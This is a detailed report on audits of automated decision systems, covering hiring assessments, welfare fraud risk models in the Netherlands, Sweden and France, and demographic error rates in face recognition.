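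It is unclear whether the shared vendor explains the excess. Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the rate of systemic rejection matched the baseline. But the experimenters had made the invented applicants about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. Suppose each person applies to four employers, and half are strong applicants with a 20% chance of rejection at each employer, while the other half are weak applicants with a 60% chance. The average chance is 40%, and if everyone faced that chance independently at each employer, 2.6% of people would be rejected by all four. With the mix of strong and weak applicants, 6.6% would be, even without shared software.

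Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of an independent measure of applicants' quality affects their finding on systemic rejection. Shared models and reused scores must account for some of the excess, but the comparison cannot show how much.

The researchers also had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of 1,000 applicants, and obtained results for 939. Even the least successful of these applicants was recommended by 52 models. Few people could apply that widely, so the researchers also simulated applications only to models that had something in common with each person's real choices. An applicant would need 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. A recommendation would only advance the applicant to a human recruiter.

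### A public employment agency in Barcelona

A vendor's scores are only one step in hiring. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) followed jobseekers through a longer process at Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency. Staff translate an employer's vacancy into search terms, enter them into TalentClue, a commercial platform, read the profiles it returns and send the employer a shortlist. The audit covers about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022.

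Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. This implies an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the difference was not significant. The shortlists looked different when the auditors separated them by type of job.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
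| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men for the worst-paid and part-time jobs but worse for the others. The vacancies they were matched with had minimum salaries averaging €1,147 less than men's, and a gap remained within 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27% of the candidates matched with vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted.

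Galdón-Clavell correctly argues that the system would have appeared fair in an audit of overall hiring, but the contrast with the table comes partly from comparing hiring with shortlisting. In 2017, when around 18% of candidates were shortlisted, shortlisting also had an overall gap of about 6.5 percentage points. If there were about as many women as men, the impact ratio was roughly 0.7, so even the pooled shortlisting figures would have failed the four-fifths rule. The hiring figures are also less reliable because Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect results from employers.

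By 2022 the gap had narrowed to less than 1.3 points, but the overall shortlisting rate had halved, which shrinks any gap measured in points. The ratio still improved, to about 0.87 on the same assumption. Audits of 2017 alone and of 2022 alone would have led to opposite conclusions, so auditors need to separate periods as well as jobs.

The audit's main weakness is that the records contain no information on candidates' skills, work experience or detailed qualifications. Some of the gap could reflect men in the pool having more experience in the better-paid occupations, but if the women had more, the true disparity would be worse than 0.786. Galdón-Clavell says that candidates' preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time jobs because staff choose the matches, but staff may well consider the hours a candidate has asked for.

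The audit also cannot establish whether the software or the staff caused the disparities. TalentClue lets users filter candidates by sex and age, but Barcelona Activa kept no record of search terms or of who used those filters. The vendor did not disclose how it ranks candidates. Nobody aged 55 or over appears in the data, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Employers or staff may have excluded older people, or someone may have removed their records from the data set.

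### When applicants do not state their race

Both audits lack group data for many people. In Barcelona, 24% of records don't list a gender. In the pymetrics data, nearly 60% of applicants have no recorded race, partly because each employer decides whether the vendor may ask about it. Fewer than half of the 1,746 positions could be tested for adverse impact on Black applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues think they undercounted the people and positions affected. The totals are very likely too low, since some of the untested positions must have gaps too. The percentages could be too high or too low, because the positions they could test tend to be the popular ones, and people who state their race may play the games differently from people who don't. Many applicants also lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule and American racial categories may not be appropriate.

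Auditors sometimes fill such gaps by estimating each person's race from their name and address. Bommasani and colleagues had no names and did not attempt this. The method mislabels some people, which usually makes a disparity look smaller. Suppose a model recommends 45% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. An auditor labels 1,000 people as Black, of whom 300 are actually white, and another 1,000 as white, of whom 100 are actually Black. The rates for the labelled groups are then 49.5% and 58.5%, and the ratio rises to 0.85, so the model passes the four-fifths rule because of the labelling errors.

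That calculation assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to people's scores, which may not be true. An address identifies Black applicants best in segregated neighbourhoods. If people from those neighbourhoods score lower than other Black applicants, the estimated gap could be too wide instead.

### Whether the tests pick good workers

Neither audit measured how well anyone did the job. Wilson and colleagues also left this question out of the 2020 audit, though they saw a confidential presentation on whether the games work and urged the company to publish the results. The 2026 figures are relevant to the first of the three legal steps for disparate impact. An employer could argue that the games identify good workers, and an applicant could answer that another test would do so with less disparate impact, but the data cannot settle either point.

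Bana suggests that employers let a random subset of applicants past the filter and see how they perform, ideally at regular intervals because jobs change faster than the models. Employers could then compare applicants the software rejected with those it recommended, and learn whether the software was worth using for anyone.

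## Audits of welfare fraud models with access to code and case files

Journalists investigating welfare fraud models in Europe have sometimes obtained the software itself, unlike the auditors in Barcelona, who had records of decisions but no access to the ranking software. In Rotterdam the journalists ran the city's model, and in Amsterdam they also found out how often that city's model was wrong when it flagged a case.

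### What each kind of access reveals

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- Black-box access covers inputs and outputs only.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output.
- White-box access opens the whole model, so the auditor can trace how it computes a result or retrain it.
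- Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: source code, training data, documentation, details of its use and the developer's own test results.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can prove that a failure exists by triggering it, but can hardly ever prove that none exists, because nobody can try every input. Most of their examples are language models and image classifiers, whose internals take special tools to study. Welfare models are far simpler, and records from outside the model are often the most useful for auditing them. Auditors can use training data to see which groups are missing and how officials decided what counted as fraud, and case files to check whether the people a model flagged had broken a rule.

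*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because a system's answers to an auditor's queries are direct evidence of how it behaves. Welfare agencies seldom grant even this access, and an outsider can't send them hundreds of invented applications. US agencies often withhold documents too. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) reports that a lawyer who had fought Michigan's unemployment fraud system still did not know, ten years after its launch, whether he had seen its actual algorithm.

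### How journalists obtained Rotterdam's model

Lighthouse Reports (2023), a nonprofit newsroom, sent more than 100 public records requests to authorities in a dozen countries. Rotterdam provided its model's source code, a list of inputs and some internal evaluations, followed by the model file after about a year of negotiation. It refused to release the training data, on privacy grounds, and instead sent a web page with charts of each variable. In the page's code, the journalists found the real rows of data behind the charts, without names or postcodes. The city confirmed that it had disclosed the data by accident and asked Lighthouse Reports to delete it. Lighthouse Reports consulted lawyers and privacy experts and decided to keep the data until publication.

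From 2017 to 2021, the city used versions of this model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients, and it investigated the roughly 1,000 with the highest scores each year. The model, which the consultancy Accenture helped build, had 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, each a sequence of up to nine questions such as "Is this person female?". Training added the trees one at a time, each to correct the errors of those before it.

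The journalists tested the model in three ways:

1. They scored everyone in the training data, counted the top 10% as high-risk, and checked which groups were over-represented there.
2. They made copies of the data that differed in one trait. In one copy everyone was a man and in the other everyone was a woman, with all other inputs unchanged.
3. They constructed profiles by setting several traits at once, and scored every row with those traits.

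The first test measures the gap between groups, and the second shows how much of that gap comes from the trait itself. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. When the journalists changed only parenthood, giving everyone one child, the factor was 1.09, so most of the gap came from other inputs that parents tend to share, such as a past relationship. Changing everyone from a man to a woman made them about 1.25 times as likely to be flagged, and changing all the inputs on Dutch proficiency from strong to poor made them 2.2 times as likely. Age had the largest effect, with younger people getting higher scores.

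The constructed profiles produced the largest contrast. The model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as a single Dutch man. But the journalists built these profiles from traits they knew would raise or lower the score, so the difference is between two extremes and is much larger than the typical gap between migrants and Dutch people. Some of the invented people may also have been implausible, such as a parent over 60 with a young child.

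### What the model file could not show

Rotterdam withheld the labels showing which people in the training data had broken the rules. Without them, the journalists could show that the model gave young mothers higher risk scores, but not whether young mothers were wrongly accused more often than others.

The model relied on age more than on any other input, but only 52 people in the training data were under 27, about 0.4% of the total, compared with nearly 7% of the city's welfare recipients. Internal documents also showed that about half of the training cases counted as fraud, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients, and that "fraud" included honest mistakes. Some of the training cases came from anonymous tips, and others from campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood.

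By the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than picking people at random. If random checks find a problem in 21% of cases, the model would wrongly flag about two people for every one it flagged correctly.

Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether people of a given sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the highest scores. The city confirmed that it had never used the script, but an auditor who had read only the code might have assumed that it had. Rotterdam said that other internal assessments had found bias, and that it changed the inputs four times before abandoning the model in 2021. External auditors had warned that year that some inputs could produce biased results and that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to a story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

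van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that officials could have spotted the biases before using the model, by reading its list of inputs against the history of Dutch suspicion towards migrant mothers. The list certainly gave enough reason for concern. It could not show the size or direction of each effect, though. Being single barely changed the scores, and Turkish speakers were under-represented in the high-risk group, which few people would have guessed from the list.

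### France and the childcare benefits scandal

France's benefits agency, CNAF, also scores recipients with a model fitted to past cases. It told the journalists that it had never audited the model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Campaigners have taken the agency to court, alleging discrimination against disabled people and people on low incomes.

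In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a machine-learning system was one part of a larger failure. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or children of migrants, and the government resigned in 2021. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), an article on legal protection against risk profiling, reports that the model scored applications for childcare and rent benefits, and officials checked those with high scores by hand. The officials knew that an application was high-risk but not why, and some said they may have searched the evidence harder in order to confirm the score.

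Officials and the rules they applied caused most of the remaining harm. Officials demanded years of paperwork, reclaimed large sums, and refused repayment plans to some parents they believed had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The tax authority's records are too poor to establish how much the scores influenced individual decisions.

### Outcomes without a model in Sweden

In Sweden, where the journalists had the opposite problem to the one in Rotterdam, the Social Insurance Agency refused to disclose its code, its inputs or even how many people its models had flagged. One official forgot to remove a reporter from an email that read "let's hope we are done with him!" However, the agency's supervisory body released data on 6,129 parents whom the agency investigated in 2017 over payments for looking after sick children. The model chose 5,082 of them, and the agency picked the other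 1,047 at random.

The journalists used the random cases to estimate how often each group made mistakes. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* found that women made no more mistakes than men but were more than 1.5 times as likely to be chosen by the model. Women without mistakes were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as men without mistakes, and flags on women were correct slightly less often. The incompatibility theorems do not justify these disparities, because they apply only when base rates differ.

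The measures gave conflicting results for people with a foreign background. Among people without mistakes, the model flagged those with a foreign background 2.4 times as often as those with a Swedish background, but its flags on people with a foreign background were correct 1.2 times as often.

The agency later designed its own fairness procedure, which the 2017 data would have passed. The procedure's first step is so lenient that a model could choose nearly four times as many women as men and still pass it.

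### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

In early 2023, the journalists asked Amsterdam for documents on Smart Check, a model the city was developing. Officials believed they had built a fair system and had little to hide, and the city released the documents at once. This gave the journalists a chance to examine both the model and its results.

A caseworker in Amsterdam checks each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The Smart Check model was meant to take over the first check, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated. The city estimated that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

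The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses, and left out sex, age, nationality and postcode. The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. An application scoring above 0.56 counted as "investigation-worthy".

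The city also consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates. The developers removed age and some other inputs in response to the council's objections, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the whole project. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

### One model and opposite verdicts

The city chose to test for bias by measuring wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in their group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The false positive rate divides the number of wrongly flagged people by the number of honest applicants in the group. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model.

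| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harsher on Dutch applicants by the last, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applicants in these data deserved investigation, and a difference of that size is enough to produce these opposite results.

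Even if the model had met the city's standard exactly, an honest non-Dutch applicant would have remained more likely to face an investigation than an honest Dutch one. Meeting the standard would have meant lowering the share of non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to 13.7%, the same as for Dutch applicants. But only about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were in the clear, so their false positive rate would have been 34%, well above the 25.9% for Dutch applicants.

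By that standard, the original model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that the caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting the training data

The developers tried to remove the gap between nationalities by reweighting the training data, which makes some cases count more than others.

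| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |

During fitting, the computer multiplies the error on each case by its weight. With these weights, both groups appear to need investigation equally often, so the model gains much less from inputs that merely hint at nationality. The developers need people's nationality to set the weights, but the finished model doesn't use it.

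On the old data, Amsterdam's reweighting made the wrongly flagged shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not examined this second gap. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs unavoidable. Better data can sometimes reduce them, but reweighting adds no new information about the applicants.

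Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, worried that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unequal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in particular districts.

By this point the city was optimistic. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for Smart Check in a public register, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did.

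### The 2023 pilot

Between April and August 2023, the city ran the model on real applications. Çapkurt reports that the model scored 1,582 of them and flagged 408 (26%). Staff went through a six-question checklist for each flagged application before deciding whether to pass it to an investigator.

The gaps had reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations and hardly improved the share that uncovered a problem.

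The city's account of the model's performance is more favourable. The municipal platform openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Neither account includes the counts needed to settle the disagreement. The city could not compare the two methods' biases during the pilot, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' first check.

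### Why the gaps may have reversed

The model flagged too many people because its training data made its scores too high for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. If a score of 0.56 was accurate when half of all cases deserved investigation, and only 7% of new applications did, then about 9% of applicants with that score would actually deserve it. The true rate is uncertain, since 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged. Lighthouse Reports points out that a higher threshold could have fixed this part of the problem.

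The reversal is harder to explain, but the old caseworkers' bias may have caused it. If they investigated Dutch applicants on weaker evidence, as their errors suggest, they would have found problems less often in those investigations, and a model fitted to the results would have scored non-Dutch applicants as riskier. Reweighting corrects for the difference in the old files, but if new applicants differ less, it overcorrects and the model flags too many Dutch applicants. This explanation fits the figures for nationality but is less convincing for the gap between men and women, which the developers had not tried to correct.

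Chance may also have contributed to the difference. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% difference would mean that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time. The pilot was probably too small to show whether the model treated men and women differently.

The target was also unreliable. The city admitted that deciding which cases were "investigation-worthy" involved subjective judgement, so some of the supposed errors may have been disagreements between officials.

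### Tests run by the city

European data protection law barred Amsterdam from giving the journalists individual applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead wrote code for their tests, and city officials ran it on the real data and sent back only totals. The totals came in four-cell tables for eight characteristics, such as sex, citizenship and parenthood. The tables covered the training, pre-pilot and pilot data, and the model before and after reweighting.

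Casper and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs them on the real ones. This protects applicants' privacy while letting outsiders choose what to test. The journalists found the gap affecting parents this way.

But the auditor has to trust the organisation under audit. The journalists saw no sign that officials had altered the numbers, and the results largely matched confidential internal reports. However, the city failed to reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from its published ones by more than rounding could explain. The journalists could not inspect the rows to find out why. The tables also covered only one characteristic at a time, so the journalists could not use them to answer de Zwart's question about migrant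 women.

An auditor working on the city's premises could have checked the rows of data without taking them away. Casper and colleagues recommend on-site audits for sensitive AI systems and cite nuclear inspections as a precedent.

### The decision to stop and the lessons people drew

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. The city council agreed in April 2024. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

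Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to test and improve the model. De Zwart thought no amount of testing would help, because the city was judging people by the past behaviour of others. Anke van der Vliet of the recipients' council was not surprised by the result and said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory too.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, was troubled that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose bias it had just measured, without a systematic attempt to correct that bias. Amsterdam has also repeatedly postponed its promised report on human bias. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, asked why governments hold software to a higher standard than people. One answer is that a single model repeats the same error across every application, though this also makes the error easier to measure and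 correct.

Çapkurt, vice-chair of the city's personal data commission, objects to the official reason for stopping. No one can exclude bias with certainty, so a city has to decide how much it will accept. Amsterdam would have done better to set that limit and the number of applications needed to test it before the pilot. Such a limit would not have satisfied de Zwart or the recipients' council, who objected to profiling applicants at all.

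Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who had supported Smart Check, told journalists in 2025 that the city would not use AI again to assess welfare applicants.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Many agencies have no data on ethnicity, so they can't run tests like Amsterdam's. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that searches for groups an algorithm treats unusually and needs no ethnicity data. They used the records of more than 250,000 students from the Dutch student finance agency.

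In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on risk profiling by governments, and for agencies to stop using it in the meantime (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). A ban would not end unequal treatment by officials. In October, Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* on an internal analysis at UWV, another Dutch benefits agency, whose fraud unit had fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The agency's board had known of the analysis since the previous December.

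De Zwart has suggested that Amsterdam use an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Since 2022, the national benefits office has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay large amounts of childcare benefit and offer them help. More than 1,800 had accepted personal guidance by June 2024. But the Netherlands Court of Audit warned in May 2025 that fraud investigators could read the notes from the guidance conversations. The office was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not entered it in the public register, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

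## Tests of face recognition on labelled photographs

Officials in Amsterdam could disagree about whether a welfare application deserved investigation, but two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Auditors of face recognition can therefore count errors directly, and black-box access is enough. They proceed in three steps:

1. Collect photographs of people whose identities they know, and label each person by traits such as sex, age, skin type or country of birth.
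2. Run one or more products on the photographs.
3. Compare error rates between groups, and between combinations of groups such as dark-skinned women and light-skinned men.

### What the software does and whom its errors harm

Some products only predict a trait, such as whether a face is male or female. An error mislabels the person but doesn't confuse them with someone else. Recognition products either compare two photographs or search a database for a face, and errors in these two tasks harm different people.

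| Task | Example | Missed match | False match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching two photographs | Unlocking a phone | The owner can't get in | A stranger gets in |
| Searching a database | Looking for a suspect among custody photographs | An offender stays unidentified | An innocent person becomes a suspect |

Patrick Grother of NIST, the US standards agency, said in 2019 that a missed match on a phone "might be merely an inconvenience", because the owner can try again. An innocent person who is put on a list of suspects cannot correct the mistake as easily.

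For both tasks, the software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and usually reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. With a higher threshold, the software reports fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of face software, tested products that guess sex, although people often cite it as evidence about face recognition. Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two existing collections of test photographs. Light-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other, while dark-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4%.

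"Gender Shades" introduced a more balanced set, made from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and skin colour in the African and Nordic countries tends towards opposite ends of the range. The portraits were also on government websites under permissive licences.

Three people labelled each face by sex and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. They used the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru merged the three lighter types into one group and the three darker types into another, since a label based on a photograph could easily be one type off. The labellers judged sex from names, titles such as "Ms" and appearance.

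In April and May 2017, they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). The table shows the share of each group that the software mislabelled.

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
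| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall accuracy can hide such a gap when most of the people in the test set are light-skinned men. In one of the older collections, 59.4% were. If IBM's product had kept the same error rate for each group on that collection, its overall error rate would have been about 5% instead of 12.1%. A developer could have reported 95% accuracy without noticing that the product failed on a third of dark-skinned women.

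Looking at one trait at a time can also mislead. Face++ did about equally well on darker and lighter men, and nearly all its errors were on women. Overall, it mislabelled 16.5% of darker faces and 4.7% of lighter ones, and those figures alone would suggest a general problem with dark skin. It may have made more errors on women because it tended to label doubtful faces as male. If so, a different threshold would have moved some of the errors from women to men, but the vendors did not let customers adjust it.

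The African portraits varied more in pose and lighting than the European ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru separately analysed the 437 South African portraits, which were of consistent quality and included both light-skinned and dark-skinned people. Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else. Differences between countries' photographs therefore can't explain the whole gap, although this subset included only about 27 lighter women. Skin colour itself may not be the cause either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting as a woman.

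### What the companies changed

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. All three original companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit.

| Product | Error on darker women, 2017 | Error on darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
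| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The overall error rates of the three named companies' products also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the companies did not improve results for dark-skinned women by making them worse for everyone else.

Publicity probably caused some of this improvement. The updates came soon after the study, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to it when announcing them. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too, from an even worse starting point. These two companies are also a very small comparison group, and nobody chose at random which companies to name. The three named companies had received the paper in December 2017, about two months before the press covered it. That private warning may have prompted some of the work, although the companies would have expected the paper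 to be published.

IBM also tested its new version and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker women, about a fifth of the rate Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, which left out many difficult faces.

### NIST's tests of recognition

In 2019, NIST published a much larger study of matching and searching, which tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. NIST reported that the gaps between groups were much larger for false matches than for missed matches, and that they appeared in many algorithms but not all. A few highly accurate search algorithms showed no detectable gap in false matches.

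Missed matches and false matches have different causes, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. Missed matches depend heavily on the photograph. Poor lighting can hide the features of a dark-skinned face, and a fixed camera may catch a very tall person at an awkward angle. False matches happen even with excellent photographs, when an algorithm gives pairs of strangers from some groups higher similarity scores than pairs from others. It may do so when the training data includes few people from those groups.

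To measure false matches, NIST compares portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 such comparisons produce a false match overall. The latest version of its summary table dates from March 2025. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, analyses the results:

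- The most accurate algorithm produced 358 times as many false matches for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The rates were roughly 1 in 50 and 1 in 15,000.
- Among the ten most accurate algorithms, the false match rate was on average about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans.
- Among the same ten, it was about 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35.

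The factor of 358 probably overstates the typical problem. It compares the worst of 50 small groups with the best, so chance inflates it. The factor of 23 is more reliable because it averages over ages, sexes and algorithms. But cameras and labelling mistakes may also differ between countries, and a wrong name on a visa photograph can look like a false match. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told FAS that racial groups differ by a factor of only about 1.5 in practice. The scientist has a commercial interest, though NIST's photographs differ from those in many real uses.

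In the June 2026 talk *Face Recognition*, Grother showed that one algorithm from 2023 had a false match rate of about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65 and 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35.

FAS followed successive versions of leading products and found that several companies had substantially reduced the ratio between groups within two or three years. At other companies, the ratio stayed the same or grew, even as overall accuracy improved.

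### Why searches multiply false matches

A false match rate of one in a million sounds negligible, but a search makes many comparisons. If each comparison has a probability *f* of a false match and the database holds *N* photographs, the probability of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is close to *N* × *f* when that product is small.

Grother gives the example of a casino that checks visitors against photographs of 500 known cheats. If *f* is one in a million, 1 visitor in 2,000 triggers a false alarm. A casino with 10,000 visitors a day would therefore have five false alarms a day.

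The make-up of the database also affects how many false matches each group gets. Another of Grother's examples has a database with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 within the smaller group, 1 in 10 million within the larger group, and zero between the groups. If police run 1,000 searches for people from each group who are not in the database, they can expect about 200 false matches for the smaller group and 8 for the larger. Adding more people from the smaller group to the database would widen the gap.

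Some search algorithms do not follow this formula, so auditors can't always predict a search product's errors from tests on pairs of photographs and have to test searches directly.

### Tests of Britain's police database

Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which specialises in measurement, tested face searches of the Police National Database for the interior ministry, the Home Office (NPL, 2025). British police use these searches to compare images from sources such as security cameras and phones with more than 19 million custody photographs. At the time, the searches used version 5.5 of a product from the vendor Cognitec.

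The main measure was the false positive identification rate, the share of searches that return a match when the person sought is not in the database. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports the following rates and a volume of about 25,000 searches a month.

| People searched for | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
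| Asian | 4% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

These rates applied at a lower threshold setting, and NPL described the problem as arising in limited circumstances. The 5.5% rate for Black people overall also depends on the share of them in the test who were women, which the rates imply was slightly more than half. If only a tenth of real searches for Black people involved women, the combined rate would be about 1.4%, still over 30 times the rate for white people.

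Biometric Update reports in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that the software, version 5.5, came out in 2020 and that Cognitec had updated it several times since. Police forces also had a reason to tolerate false positives. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the biased one. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

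The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. But false positives may be too rare for a test to detect a gap between groups. If the true rates were 0.02% for one group and 0.1% for another, a laboratory that ran 5,000 searches for each would expect one false positive in the first group and five in the second. Chance could easily explain that fivefold difference.

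### From a match to a wrongful arrest

FAS counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition by March 2026, mostly of Black people. In June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at over a dozen. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these counts, because police rarely publish how many searches they run or how the resulting cases end. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests after face recognition searches in their first five years of using the technology.

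The American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's Rekognition on members of Congress, using the default confidence threshold of 80%, and found that it matched 28 of them to mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for law enforcement, and that a database in which people of colour were overrepresented would produce more false matches for them. Both points are reasonable, but a police department that kept the default setting would have had the same problem with false matches.

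Some police systems apply no threshold and always return a fixed number of the most similar faces, for example eight. If the offender is not in the database, all eight people are innocent, even if the algorithm had a low false match rate in a benchmark. Whether they are wrongly accused depends on what officers do next.

Accuracy falls quickly as photographs get worse. FAS reports that the best system for mugshots misses about 1 match in 500, but about 1 in 30 when it compares kiosk photographs with visa photographs. Security footage is usually worse than either. Grother also shows that tiny images, such as a face of 32 by 24 pixels, can produce high similarity scores between strangers, so a search with a blurred picture can return a false suspect instead of no result.

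Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit, after software matched him to a grainy picture of a partly hidden, hooded face. In another case, the police picture was too poor to produce a result, so a detective who thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead.

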